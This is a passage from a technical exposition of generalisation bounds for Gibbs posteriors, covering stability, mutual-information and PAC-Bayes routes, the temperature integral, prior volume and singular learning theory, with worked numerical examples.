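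Heavy-tailed data make the estimate noisy even when its bias is small. For a Gaussian mean at large γ, the estimate is approximately 2/n times the sample variance, so a single outlier can dominate it. If the data have finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, the gap is finite but its estimate has infinite variance.

Poor sampling is the most dangerous failure for large models, because it makes generalisation look better than it is. A sampler stuck at one point gives zero variance for every example, and so an estimated gap of zero. To reduce this risk, Watanabe restarted the sampler ten times from different initial values for each training set in the network experiment. Where training only approximates the Gibbs posterior, even a perfect estimate of the variance may be misleading. The derivative rule relies on the exponential form of the density, so the variance of the losses under another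 distribution need not measure how that distribution changes with the data.

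## How tight the three routes are at each temperature

For losses between 0 and 1, the information, stability and covariance routes all give the same worst-case bound on the expected gap, γ/(2n). They differ in their assumptions and in what else they provide.

| Route | Assumptions (beyond independent examples) | Result for the gap | Kind of guarantee | Computable from the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
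| Mutual information alone | loss sub-Gaussian over the data, scale σ; any learner | ≤ √(2σ²I/n) | expectation | only with a cap on I, such as log k for k hypotheses |
| Mutual information plus exact formula | the same, and an exact Gibbs posterior | ≤ 2σ²γ/n | expectation | yes, if σ is known |
| Uniform stability | loss in [0,1]; KL penalty over a convex set of distributions | ≤ γ/(2n) | expectation; for exact Gibbs posteriors, also a single draw with high probability | yes |
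| Replace-one identity | exact Gibbs posterior; loss sub-Gaussian over the posterior, scale τ | ≤ 2τ²γ/n | expectation | yes, if τ is known |
| Loss covariance | exact Gibbs posterior; finite variances along the path | equality | expectation | only as an estimate, without a guarantee |

How far γ/(2n) overstates the gap depends on the temperature. A problem with only two predictors can be solved exactly at every γ.

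### Two predictors and a fair coin

Each example is a fair coin flip z, equal to 0 or 1. Predictor A has loss z, predictor B has loss 1 − z, and the prior gives each probability 1/2. Both have a population risk of 1/2, so any preference for one of them comes from chance in the training sample.

Let m be the mean of 1 − 2zᵢ over the sample. The training losses of A and B are then (1 − m)/2 and (1 + m)/2, and the posterior probability of A exceeds that of B by tanh(γm/2). The average training loss is 1/2 − (m/2)·tanh(γm/2), and therefore

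gap = E[ (m/2) · tanh(γm/2) ].

The typical size of m is 1/√n. When γ is well below √n, tanh(x) is close to x, and since E[m²] = 1/n the gap is about γ/(4n). When γ is well above √n, the posterior picks the luckier predictor on almost every sample, and the gap tends to E|m|/2, or about 0.4/√n. For n = 100 the values are:

| γ | exact gap | mutual-information bound √(I/2n) | worst-case bound γ/(2n) |
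|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0207 | 0.0217 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0393 | 0.0532 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0398 | 0.0565 | 5 |

The third column uses the true mutual information, which a learner would not know in practice. It stays within a factor of 1.5 of the gap at every temperature. The last column is looser because the next step replaces I by the larger quantity I + Lau = γ·gap. At γ = 1, I and Lau are almost equal, so the replacement roughly doubles I. At γ = 1,000, I is 0.64 and Lau is 39.2, so it multiplies I by 62.

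The earlier bound of √(log k/(2n)) for k hypotheses can be computed without knowing the data distribution, and it is 0.059 here at every temperature. We can therefore use the smaller of this bound and γ/(2n). The γ/(2n) bound is smaller when γ is below √(2n·log k), which is about 12 here.

### The constant at high temperature

The factor of 2 at γ = 1 is not special to this example. Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, hold γ fixed while n grows. For bounded losses they show that the mutual and lautum information become equal to leading order, and that for losses in [0,1] the gap is eventually at most γ/((4 − δ)n) for any δ > 0. They also give the leading term,

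gap ≈ (γ/n) · E_Z[ Var_{ρ*}( ℓ(W, Z) − L(W) ) ],

where ρ* is the posterior that the learner would have with unlimited data. In the coin example the variance is 1/4, which gives γ/(4n).

Their theorem does not specify how large n must be. The variance formula of the previous section gives a version that holds for every n. The distributions G_t on the path between neighbouring posteriors differ from the posterior based on the other n − 1 examples only through one example's worth of loss, so their densities exceed that posterior's by a factor of at most e^(γ/n). The two examples being exchanged are independent of that posterior. For a fixed hypothesis, the average squared difference between its losses on two independent examples is twice the variance of its loss, which is at most 1/2. Together these give

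gap ≤ e^(γ/n) · γ/(4n),

which improves on γ/(2n) whenever γ is below about 0.69n. The coin example shows that the constant 1/4 cannot be lowered further. This does not contradict the earlier finding that uniform stability can reach tanh(γ/(2n)), because uniform stability concerns the worst sample and the worst replacement, whereas the expected gap averages over both.

The one-example-at-a-time calculation also becomes more accurate at high temperature. In the Gaussian-mean example with n = 100 and γ = 50, the single-example terms added up to only about half the true total. With n = 10,000 and the same γ, they add up to 0.00980, and the true total is 0.00990. Zhu and Bu prove that for bounded losses the difference shrinks faster than 1/n at fixed γ, and they find the same behaviour for a Gaussian mean, although its loss is unbounded.

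### Large γ: random labels and small classes

At γ = 1,000 the worst-case bound is 5 and the gap is 0.04. Whether a better proof could bring the bound down to the gap depends on the hypothesis class.

Consider a classifier that is a lookup table. Its inputs never repeat, and under the prior the label that it assigns to each input is an independent fair coin flip. The posterior then treats each training label separately. It assigns the wrong label to a given training input with probability 1/(1 + e^(γ/n)), and on a new input it is wrong half the time. The gap in error rate is exactly

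gap = 1/2 − 1/(1 + e^(γ/n)) = ½ · tanh( γ/(2n) ).

The lookup table's generalisation gap is about γ/(4n) for small γ, 0.23 at γ = n, 0.38 at γ = 2n, and almost 1/2 at γ = 8n. A bound that depends only on γ and n must hold for every class, including the lookup table, so it can never be smaller than this gap. When γ is much larger than n, such a bound is at least about 1/2, the error rate of guessing in two-class problems. No refinement of the three routes can go below this gap unless it uses something about the hypotheses or the data.

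Real networks come close enough to the lookup table for this to matter. Maurer and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 1,500 units, on 8,000 images with random labels, using noisy gradient steps at γ = 64,000, so γ/(2n) is 4. The training error fell to about 0.1, while the true error on random labels is 1/2, a gap of about 0.4. A lookup table at the same temperature would fit the labels more completely, with a training error of 0.0003. This comparison is rough, since training minimised a smooth substitute for the error rate and the sampling was approximate. With the true labels of the MNIST handwritten digits, the same network at the same γ generalises well. The next section covers bounds that use the training data to distinguish the two cases.

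For the two predictors, however, the blow-up is an artefact of the proof. Each route makes a worst-case assumption that becomes unrealistic when γ is large. Uniform stability assumes a sample in which the two predictors are nearly tied, so that replacing one example can swing the posterior. At γ = 1,000 this happens only if the numbers of heads and tails differ by at most 2. The covariance route assumes that the variance of the loss difference is 1 along the whole path. The variance actually averages 0.50 at γ = 1, 0.41 at γ = 10 and 0.008 at γ = 1,000, because the posterior has usually settled on one predictor.

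The same is true of smooth problems with few parameters, such as the Gaussian mean, whose gap stays below 2/n at every γ.

The size of the class also determines when the worst-case bound stops being useful, which for k predictors happens by about γ = √(2n·log k). A lookup table can label n training points in 2ⁿ ways, so k = 2ⁿ and this limit is about 1.18n. Consistent with this, the gap levels off once γ passes √n for two predictors and n for the lookup table.

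Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, gives a bound for a single draw that stays finite as γ grows. Suppose that the hypotheses with the lowest training loss have total prior probability p > 0. Then, for losses in [0,1] and any γ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

κ( L_S(W), L(W) ) ≤ ( log(1/p) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where κ(a, b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Take 100 classifiers with equal prior weight, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. If only one classifier is best and it makes no training errors, its risk is at most 0.012. If ten classifiers tie with no training errors, the bound falls to 0.009, since p is ten times larger. With a continuous prior and a single best point, p is zero and this bound gives nothing.

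### The zero-temperature limit

For continuous parameters, Aminian and colleagues calculate the limit from the exact formula. Suppose that the training loss has a unique minimiser W*(S) and that its matrix of second derivatives there, the Hessian H*(S), is non-singular, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. As γ grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian with mean W* and covariance (H*)⁻¹/γ. Inserting this Gaussian into (I + Lau)/γ cancels the γ and leaves

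gap → E_product[ ½WᵀH*W ] − E_joint[ ½WᵀH*W ] + E[ (W* − E[W*])ᵀ( H*W* − E[H*W*] ) ].

If the Hessian is the same matrix H for every sample, the first two terms cancel and the limit is the trace of H·Cov(W*). The gap then depends on how much the minimiser varies between samples, weighted by the curvature of the loss. For the Gaussian mean, the squared loss has Hessian 2 and the sample average has variance 1/n, so the limit is 2/n, as found earlier.

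With log-loss the minimiser is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Under standard regularity conditions, its covariance for large n is J⁻¹𝓘J⁻¹/n, where 𝓘 and J are the gradient covariance and the Hessian from the previous section. The limiting gap is then

trace(𝓘J⁻¹)/n.

This equals the value given earlier for regular models at fixed β. If the model contains the true distribution, the gap reduces to d/n for d parameters, which is the correction in the Akaike information criterion for comparing models. The gap can be larger if the model doesn't contain the true distribution. For example, a Gaussian model with fixed variance 1 and unknown mean has d = 1. If the data have variance 4, then 𝓘 = 4 and J = 1, so with n = 100 the gap is 0.04 instead of 0.01.

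The derivation replaces the training loss by a quadratic around W*(S). This approximation becomes accurate for the posterior itself as γ grows, because the posterior narrows. But the exact formula also involves an output W drawn independently of S, which typically lies about 1/√n away from W*(S) however large γ is. The derived result is therefore exact for quadratic losses, such as squared error for a mean, and otherwise gives the leading term for large n.

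The non-singular Hessian is the more restrictive condition. If a network with one output fits its n training examples exactly under squared loss, its Hessian is a sum of n rank-one matrices. The Hessian's rank is therefore at most n, so it is singular when the network has more parameters than examples. The smallest network that Maurer and colleagues trained had 392,500 parameters, and most of their experiments used at most 8,000 examples. The limit d/n assumes many examples per parameter, so it does not describe such networks.

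For several isolated minimisers with exactly the same training loss, Aminian and colleagues bound the gap under a uniform prior by an equally weighted average over the minimisers. Equal weights are justified when the tie comes from a symmetry, such as swapping two hidden units, because the curvature is then the same at each minimum. In general, a flatter minimum gets more weight. Kuzborskij and colleagues show this for the Gibbs density of the population risk, where the limiting weight of a global minimum is proportional to 1/√(det H). In one dimension, minima with curvatures 1 and 100 would get 10/11 and 1/11 of the probability.

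If two separate minima have almost the same population risk, which one has the lower training loss varies from sample to sample. The output then jumps between them, as it does between the two predictors, and the gap can be of order 1/√n even though the loss is smooth. The 1/n limit applies only once n is large enough that the same minimum has the lower training loss on nearly every sample.

### What choosing γ costs

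A small gap does not mean a small risk, because a learner with a low γ largely ignores the data. The earlier bound on the expected risk compared the Gibbs posterior with the single best hypothesis. The same argument works for any distribution ρ over hypotheses fixed before seeing the data, with average risk L(ρ) = E_ρ[L]:

E[L(W)] ≤ L(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/γ + γ/(2n).

The right side is smallest at γ = √(2n·KL(ρ‖π)), where the two penalty terms add up to √(2·KL(ρ‖π)/n).

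This derivation discards the KL penalty that the learner itself has paid and then adds a separate charge for the gap. Keeping the penalty gives a better result. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the posterior and the prior, with g = γ(L − L_S), and average over samples. For losses in [0,1],

E[L(W)] ≤ E[ L_S(W) + KL(ρ_S‖π)/γ ] + γ/(8n) ≤ L(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/γ + γ/(8n).

Alquier proves a high-probability version with the same γ/(8n), adding log(1/ε)/γ for confidence 1 − ε. The best γ doubles to √(8n·KL), and the penalty halves to √(KL/(2n)). For 100 equally weighted classifiers and 1,000 examples, the penalty falls from 0.096 to 0.048. Alquier obtains the same penalty for plain empirical risk minimisation, up to the confidence term.

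For k equally weighted hypotheses, Xu and Raginsky set γ = 2√(n·log k) and state a penalty of √(log k/n). Their bound gives 1.5·√(log k/n) at this γ, but the stated penalty is still correct because the bound with γ/(8n) gives 0.75·√(log k/n).

The penalty grows substantially only when γ is far from its best value. Multiplying the best γ by c multiplies the penalty by (c + 1/c)/2, which is 1.25 for a factor of two in either direction and about 5 for a factor of ten. For example, Alquier's formula for the best γ with M hypotheses has a misprint that puts log(M/ε) in the denominator under the square root instead of the numerator. With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the printed formula gives γ = 32 and a penalty of 0.238, while the correct formula gives γ = 247 and a penalty of 0.062.

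The best γ depends on KL(ρ‖π) for a good ρ, which the learner does not know in advance. Results for a fixed γ do not cover a γ chosen after looking at the data. Alquier fixes a finite grid of values beforehand, adds the logarithm of the grid's size to the numerator of the KL term, and then picks the value with the smallest bound. With n = 10,000, the grid 1, e, e², …, e⁹ has ten values and adds log 10 ≈ 2.3. A grid of all whole numbers from 1 to n would add 9.2. The nearest value on the geometric grid is within a factor of √e of the best γ, which increases the penalty by at most 13%.

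The prior affects the penalty too. Xu and Raginsky order an infinite list of hypotheses by how promising they seem beforehand and give the i-th a prior probability of 6/(π²i²), where π ≈ 3.14. At γ = √n the penalty is at most (2·log k + 1)/√n, where k is the position of the best hypothesis. With 10,000 examples this bound is 0.01 if the best hypothesis comes first and 0.09 if it comes fiftieth.

When the parameters are continuous, ρ cannot be a single point, so Alquier uses a narrow Gaussian around a good parameter vector w*. Suppose the loss has slope at most K, the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s in each of d directions, and ρ has standard deviation s/√n. Then L(ρ) is at most L(w*) + K·s·√(d/n), and the KL divergence is about ‖w*‖²/(2s²) + (d/2)·(log n − 1). With d = 10, n = 10,000, s = 1 and ‖w*‖ = 1, the divergence is 41.5 and the penalty √(KL/(2n)) is 0.046.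 With d = 392,500 and n = 8,000, the penalty is about 10, so no choice of γ makes this bound useful.

Kuzborskij and colleagues replace the number of parameters with an effective dimension that gives little weight to directions in which the risk is nearly flat. For a penalty λ‖w‖² and Hessian eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d at a minimum, the effective dimension is the sum of h_j/(h_j + 2λ). With λ = 0.05, ten eigenvalues of 1 and 990 eigenvalues of 0.001 give an effective dimension of 19 instead of 1,000. For quadratic risks, their bound on the excess risk near the minimum is of order (effective dimension)/γ + γ/√n. The second term falls more slowly with n than γ/(2n) does, which they attribute to the bound's generality. Their global result assumes isolated minima, which large networks usually lack.

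A γ that minimises a bound need not minimise the risk. Suppose the coin in the two-predictor example shows 1 with probability 0.4, so that A has a risk of 0.4 and B a risk of 0.6. With n = 100:

| γ | exact gap | expected risk | γ/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.490 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0112 | 0.431 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0054 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0052 | 0.404 | 5 |

The gap is smallest at γ = 1, where the risk is highest because the posterior has barely moved from the prior. As γ grows, the gap rises, then falls as the posterior settles on the better predictor for nearly every sample. The bound with γ/(2n) is minimised at γ = 12, where it guarantees a risk of 0.518, which is worse than ignoring the data. The bound with γ/(8n) is minimised at γ = 24, where it guarantees 0.459. The actual risk keeps falling well beyond both values of γ. Alquier warns more generally that a γ obtained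 by minimising a loose bound is likely to perform poorly, because γ changes the learner as well as the bound.

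## Bounds computed from the training data

A bound that depends only on γ and n has the same value for real and random labels. A PAC-Bayes bound can differ between the two because it depends on the KL divergence between the prior and the posterior learned from the training sample. For a Gibbs posterior, the training losses alone determine this divergence.

### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Let g(w, S) be any function of a hypothesis and a sample, usually some measure of the gap between L(w) and L_S(w) multiplied by n. Let π be a prior fixed before the data arrive, and let

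M = E_S E_π[ exp(g(W, S)) ].

For a learner with output distribution ρ_S, each of these statements holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

single draw: g(W, S) ≤ log( ρ_S(W)/π(W) ) + log(M/δ),

posterior average: E_{ρ_S}[ g(W, S) ] ≤ KL(ρ_S‖π) + log(M/δ).

The probability is over the sample and the draw of W in the first statement, and over the sample only in the second. The theorem appears in this general form in Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*.

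To prove the single-draw form, let Y be g(W, S) minus the log density ratio. When exp(Y) is averaged over draws from ρ_S, the density ratio cancels, leaving the average of exp(g) under the prior. The mean of exp(Y) over samples and draws is therefore at most M. By Markov's inequality, exp(Y) exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ, so Y exceeds log(M/δ) with probability at most δ.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives E_ρ[g] − KL(ρ‖π) ≤ log E_π[exp(g)] for every posterior ρ. The right side does not depend on ρ, and Markov's inequality bounds it by log(M/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, so the resulting bound on E_ρ[g] holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

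The prior must not depend on the sample because of M. With a fixed prior, one can average over samples first, separately for each w, and the choice of w then plays no part. For losses in [0,1], n ≥ 8 and g = n·κ(L_S, L), where κ(a, b) is again the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, this gives M ≤ 2√n. Hence

κ( L_S(W), L(W) ) ≤ B, with B = ( log(ρ_S(W)/π(W)) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

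The same holds for posterior averages, with the KL divergence in place of the log ratio. The risk is then at most the largest b with κ(L_S(W), b) ≤ B, which a computer finds easily. Maurer and colleagues also use an explicit but looser version,

L(W) ≤ L_S(W) + √( 2·L_S(W)·B ) + 2B.

At zero training loss the exact answer is 1 − e^(−B), about half of the explicit version's 2B when B is small.

Other choices of g give other bounds. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* shows that the tightest choice is the Cramér function of a distribution that dominates the fluctuations of the loss. The Cramér function of a distribution is the convex conjugate of its log moment generating function. For losses in [0,1], the dominating distribution is a Bernoulli distribution, and its Cramér function is κ.

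The linear choice g = γ(L − L_S) is looser but leads directly to the Gibbs posterior. For losses in [0,1], M is at most exp(γ²/(8n)), which gives the high-probability bound from the previous section:

E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L_S] + KL(ρ‖π)/γ + γ/(8n) + log(1/δ)/γ.

Only the first two terms depend on ρ. They add up to the penalised objective of the first section, so the Gibbs posterior at γ minimises the bound, and the minimum is −(1/γ)·log Z_γ plus the last two terms.

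A Gibbs posterior also minimises the κ version, since no distribution at the same KL divergence from the prior has a lower average training loss. The best γ depends on the sample, which is allowed because the κ version holds for all posteriors at once and γ does not appear in M. The linear version needs a grid of values of γ, as described in the previous section.

### Priors built from the data distribution

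The prior may not depend on the sample, but it may depend on the unknown distribution that produced the sample. The best such prior is the average posterior ρ̄, for which the expected KL divergence equals the mutual information I(W;S). Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, points out that ρ̄ is as unknown as the data distribution, and replaces it with

ρ*_β(w) ∝ π(w) · exp(−β·L(w)),

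which is the earlier distribution ρ* at inverse temperature β. Catoni calls this localisation, because the prior already concentrates on hypotheses with low risk. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) presents it as the second half of an alternating procedure: the Gibbs posterior is the best posterior for a given prior, and ρ̄ is the best prior for a given posterior.

Nobody can compute ρ*_β, but one can bound the divergence from it. Take β = γ. The log-ratio of ρ_γ to ρ*_γ is γ(L − L_S) minus a constant, and Jensen's inequality bounds the constant, which gives

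KL(ρ_γ‖ρ*_γ) ≤ γ·( E_{ρ_γ}[L − L_S] − E_{ρ*_γ}[L − L_S] ).

The first expectation is the gap that we want to bound. The second belongs to a distribution that does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and with probability 1 − δ it is no lower than −√(log(1/δ)/(2n)). Inserting both in the PAC-Bayes theorem with prior ρ*_γ, and using κ(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)², gives a quadratic inequality for the gap. Its solution is

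E_{ρ_γ}[L − L_S] ≤ γ/(2n) + √( log(2√n/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This is the familiar γ/(2n), now with high probability, plus a sampling error that does not multiply γ.

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, developed Catoni's idea into bounds of this kind. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*, refined the approach by using Hoeffding's inequality for the second expectation. With n = 10,000, γ = 100 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the bound is 0.026, close to the 0.022 that Maurer's stability argument gives for a single draw. Aminian and colleagues build the prior from any known distribution instead of the true one, which makes the prior itself accessible. Their bound matches that of Lever and colleagues when the two distributions are the same.

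One can also use the Gibbs posterior itself as the prior. The KL divergence is then zero, but the order of the averages in M can no longer be swapped, so any bound on M has to account for the prior's dependence on the sample. Rivasplata and colleagues bound M using a stability argument and obtain a gap of order 1/√n + γ/n, which gives the 0.10 quoted earlier for the same n and γ.

These bounds need only γ, n, δ and a loss in [0,1], so they too are vacuous once γ is well above n.

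### The temperature integral

The constant in the Gibbs density depends on the data, and one can recover it by following the learner from γ = 0 upwards. Write m(t) for the average training loss under the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature t. Differentiating Z_t = E_π[exp(−t·L_S)] shows that −log Z_t increases at the rate m(t). Since Z₀ = 1,

−log Z_γ = ∫₀^γ m(t) dt.

Substituting this in the density gives

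log( ρ_γ(w)/π(w) ) = ∫₀^γ m(t) dt − γ·L_S(w),

KL(ρ_γ‖π) = ∫₀^γ m(t) dt − γ·m(γ).

The KL divergence is therefore the area between the curve m(t) and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. Maurer and colleagues note that this identity is standard in statistical mechanics, but that researchers studying generalisation had mostly overlooked it.

The curve never rises, so if one measures m at a few inverse temperatures and uses each value until the next measurement, the sum is at least the true area and the resulting bound stays valid. In the earlier example with three classifiers, the average losses were 0.230, 0.197 and 0.165 at γ = 0, 5 and 10. The sum over the two intervals is 2.135, and subtracting 10 × 0.165 gives an upper bound of 0.485 on the divergence, which is exactly 0.323. Using the loss at the right end of each interval gives 0.16, which is too low.

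Suppose that n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and that a learner measures the mean loss at γ = 0, 100 and 300 before drawing a hypothesis at γ = 1,000. The learner does this once with the real labels and once with random labels.

| Range of t | mean loss, real labels | area | mean loss, random labels | area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100 to 300 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.48 | 96 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 0.1 | 70 | 0.4 | 280 |
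| Total | | 160 | | 426 |

If the hypothesis has zero training loss, its log density ratio is at most the whole area. The confidence term log(2√n/δ) is 7.1. For the real labels, the explicit formula gives a risk bound of 2 × 167.1/1,000 ≈ 0.33, and exact inversion of κ lowers it to 0.15. For the random labels, the explicit formula gives a bound of about 0.87. Both hypotheses fit their training data perfectly, and only the losses at smaller γ distinguish them.

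For the random labels, exact inversion gives a bound of 0.35, which is below the risk of 1/2 that every classifier has on such labels. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that the probability of drawing a hypothesis with zero training loss is at most 0.05 when the loss curve is this high. A more plausible draw at γ = n has a training loss of 0.3. Its log ratio is at most 426 − 300 = 126, and exact inversion gives a bound of 0.56, just above the true risk. The explicit formula gives 0.85.

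The lookup table from the previous section allows an exact check of the bound, because its loss curve is m(t) = 1/(1 + e^(t/n)). With n = 1,000 and γ = n, the training loss is 0.269, the KL divergence is 110.9, and the bound on the risk is 0.508. At γ = 8n, the training loss is 0.0003 and the bound is 0.504. The true risk is 0.5 at both temperatures, so the bound exceeds it by less than 0.01, even where γ/(2n) equals 4.

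Computing the bound requires samples from the Gibbs posterior at several inverse temperatures, but no test data or knowledge of the data distribution. Measuring the mean loss at more inverse temperatures gives a smaller area. In the example above, if the real labels also gave a mean loss of 0.03 at γ = 500, the area would fall from 160 to 125 and the bound from 0.15 to 0.12. The loss in κ can differ from the loss in the exponent, so a learner can measure the area with a smooth training loss and still bound the error rate. Exact samples are hard to obtain, and Maurer and colleagues approximate them with noisy gradient steps in the neural-network experiments described in the next section.

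Catoni's localised priors fit naturally with the integral. With ρ*_β as the prior, the log density ratio of W is at most

∫_β^γ m(t) dt − (γ − β)·L_S(W) + β·( L(W) − L_S(W) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) ).

A term proportional to the gap has replaced the area to the left of β. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes Catoni's general technique, which bounds the divergence from a localised prior by the divergence from a Gibbs distribution computed on the sample. In the example with real labels, β = 100 removes an area of 50 and adds a term of about 17. With the failure probability of 0.05 split equally between the two events, the bound falls from 0.154 to 0.126. The value of β must be fixed in advance.

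Dziugaite and Roy let the prior depend on the sample if it is chosen in a differentially private way, and Rivasplata and colleagues generalise this approach. The bound then includes a penalty that grows with the privacy parameter ε. With the Gibbs posterior at β = 100 as the prior, ε is 0.2 and the penalty is about 30 nats. This also reduces the 50 nats, but by less than localisation does.

### Prior volume and flat minima

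Maurer bounds the partition function by counting only hypotheses that fit about as well as the one the learner drew. Let φ(u) be the prior probability of all hypotheses with training loss at most u. For any number r, these hypotheses alone contribute at least φ(L_S(W) + r)·exp(−γ(L_S(W) + r)) to Z_γ. Substituting this in the density ratio cancels the training loss of W and leaves

log( ρ_γ(W)/π(W) ) ≤ γr + log( 1/φ(L_S(W) + r) ).

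The bound holds for every r, so one can choose the r that makes it tightest for the given sample and draw. At r = 1 the second term is zero for losses in [0,1], and the log ratio is at most γ. At r = 0 the first term is zero. If the best-fitting hypotheses have positive prior probability p, the log ratio is at most log(1/p) at every temperature, which gives the low-temperature bound of the previous section. With 0–1 loss, the best-fitting hypotheses can have positive prior probability even when the weights are continuous. If some classifier gets every training example right with a positive margin, so do all classifiers with nearly the same weights, and a prior with positive density gives this set positive probability.

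Researchers have long suspected that flat minima, where the training loss stays low over a wide region of weights, generalise better than sharp ones. The volume bound supports this for Gibbs posteriors, but it depends on the total prior probability of all the low-loss regions, not just the one around the drawn hypothesis. A network in a sharp minimum therefore has the same guarantee as one in a flat minimum with the same training loss.

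Dinh and colleagues objected to explanations based on flatness because rescaling a network's weights can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. Maurer answers that a change of coordinates must also transform the prior, which leaves the prior probability of a region unchanged. If the prior is held fixed instead, rescaling moves the network to a different point under that prior, where the density may be much lower.

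If n binary labels are fair coin flips, a fixed classifier matches all of them with probability 2^(−n). The prior probability of a perfect fit therefore averages exactly 2^(−n) over random labelings, whatever the architecture or prior. For n = 1,000 this is about 10^(−301). A large network may still be able to fit the labels perfectly, but for almost every random labeling, the parameters that do so have tiny prior probability. Maurer proves a more general version that limits the prior probability of any training loss well below the lowest achievable risk.

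The required volumes are too small to measure directly. Maurer considers a dataset like MNIST with 10,000 examples, a test error of about 0.01 and γ = 100,000. An r of 0.001 and a prior probability of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44), make both terms equal to 100. At zero training loss, the resulting risk bound is about 0.02, which is the right order of magnitude. But finding one hypothesis in that region would take more than 10^43 draws from the prior on average. The temperature integral avoids this problem because each posterior is a small step from the one before. It also gives the exact log ratio, whereas the volume argument gives only an upper bound.

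### Effective dimension in singular models

The volume argument also explains how fast the KL divergence grows with γ. Let R(w) = L(w) − min L be the excess risk, and suppose the prior probability that R(w) ≤ u shrinks like u^λ as u → 0. The average of exp(−γR) under the prior then shrinks like γ^(−λ), and its negative logarithm grows like λ·log γ. Raising γ tenfold therefore adds about 2.3λ nats to the KL divergence.

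For a regular model with d parameters, R is quadratic near its minimum. The region R ≤ u is a ball of radius proportional to √u, so λ = d/2. In singular models λ can be much smaller. It is the real log canonical threshold, the constant that appeared earlier in Watanabe's formula for the generalisation loss of singular models. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, define it through the function

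ζ(s) = ∫ R(w)^s π(w) dw,

which is finite for positive s and has an analytic continuation to the whole complex plane apart from poles. The poles are negative rational numbers, and λ is minus the largest. For a prior probability of exactly u^λ between 0 and 1, the integral is λ/(s + λ), which has its pole at −λ.

Wang and Yang work through the example R = (x² + y²)z². Substituting y = x·v turns R into x²z²(1 + v²) and multiplies the volume element by |x|. Adding one to each coordinate's power in the volume element and dividing by its power in R gives 2/2 = 1 for x and 1/2 for z. The other chart, with x and y exchanged, gives the same values. The smallest ratio is λ, so λ = 1/2, compared with 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters. Only z determines λ because almost all the low-risk volume lies near the plane z = 0.

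Turning this into a guarantee requires control of the difference between the training loss and the population risk near the minimum. Wang and Yang assume a Bernstein-type condition. Let D(w) be the loss of w minus the loss of a best hypothesis on the same example, so that E[D(w)] = R(w). For some constants V and b, every w and every |t| ≤ 1/(2b),

E[ exp( t·(D(w) − R(w)) ) ] ≤ exp( t²·V·R(w)/2 ).

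The fluctuations of D must therefore vanish as the risk approaches its minimum, which allows a rate faster than 1/√n. For squared loss with predictions in [−B, B] and noise that is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the condition holds with V = 32B² + 4σ². It also holds near the optimum for log-loss with bounded outputs, if neither label ever has a probability close to zero.

Let γ = ωn with ω below both 2/V and 1/(2b), so that ω is the inverse temperature per example. Applying PAC-Bayes bounds in both directions, from training loss to risk and back, removes the sample from the right side. With probability at least 1 − δ,

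E_{ρ_γ}[R] ≤ 2/( (1 − ωV/2)·ωn ) · ( λ·log n + log(2/δ) + C ),

where C does not depend on n. If several coordinates tie for the smallest ratio, a log log n term lowers the bound slightly. This theorem bounds the excess risk, not the generalisation gap.

| Bound | Growth of the complexity term with γ | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Localised prior at the same γ | the gap bound grows as γ/(2n) | γ, n and δ |
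| Temperature integral | area under the loss curve, at most γ | mean training loss at several inverse temperatures |
| Prior volume | at most γ, levelling off at log(1/p) if p > 0 | prior probability of low training loss |
| Singular learning theory | λ·log γ, for γ up to a fixed fraction of n | λ or an upper bound on it, V, b and C |

Logarithmic growth is much slower than linear growth, but the theorem does not cover low temperatures. For squared loss with B = 1 and σ = 1, V is 36 and γ must stay below about 0.056n. The factor in front of the bracket is smallest at ω = 1/V, where it equals 144/n. For a regular model with ten parameters and 10,000 examples, λ is 5 and the bound is about 0.72 before adding C, while the excess risk in this setting cannot exceed 4.

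Part of the logarithm comes from a prior spread over the whole parameter space. The mean excess risk at inverse temperature t is about λ/t, so its integral from 0 to γ grows like λ·log γ, but its integral from γ/2 to γ is only λ·log 2. With a localised prior at β = γ/2, the bound would include only the second integral, plus a term proportional to the gap.

Because λ depends on the unknown true function, in practice one uses an upper bound. The bound d/2 is always available but does not account for the singular structure. For ReLU networks (networks whose units output zero for negative inputs), Wang and Yang bound λ by half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the true function, however large the trained network is. This bound applies only if such a network exists.

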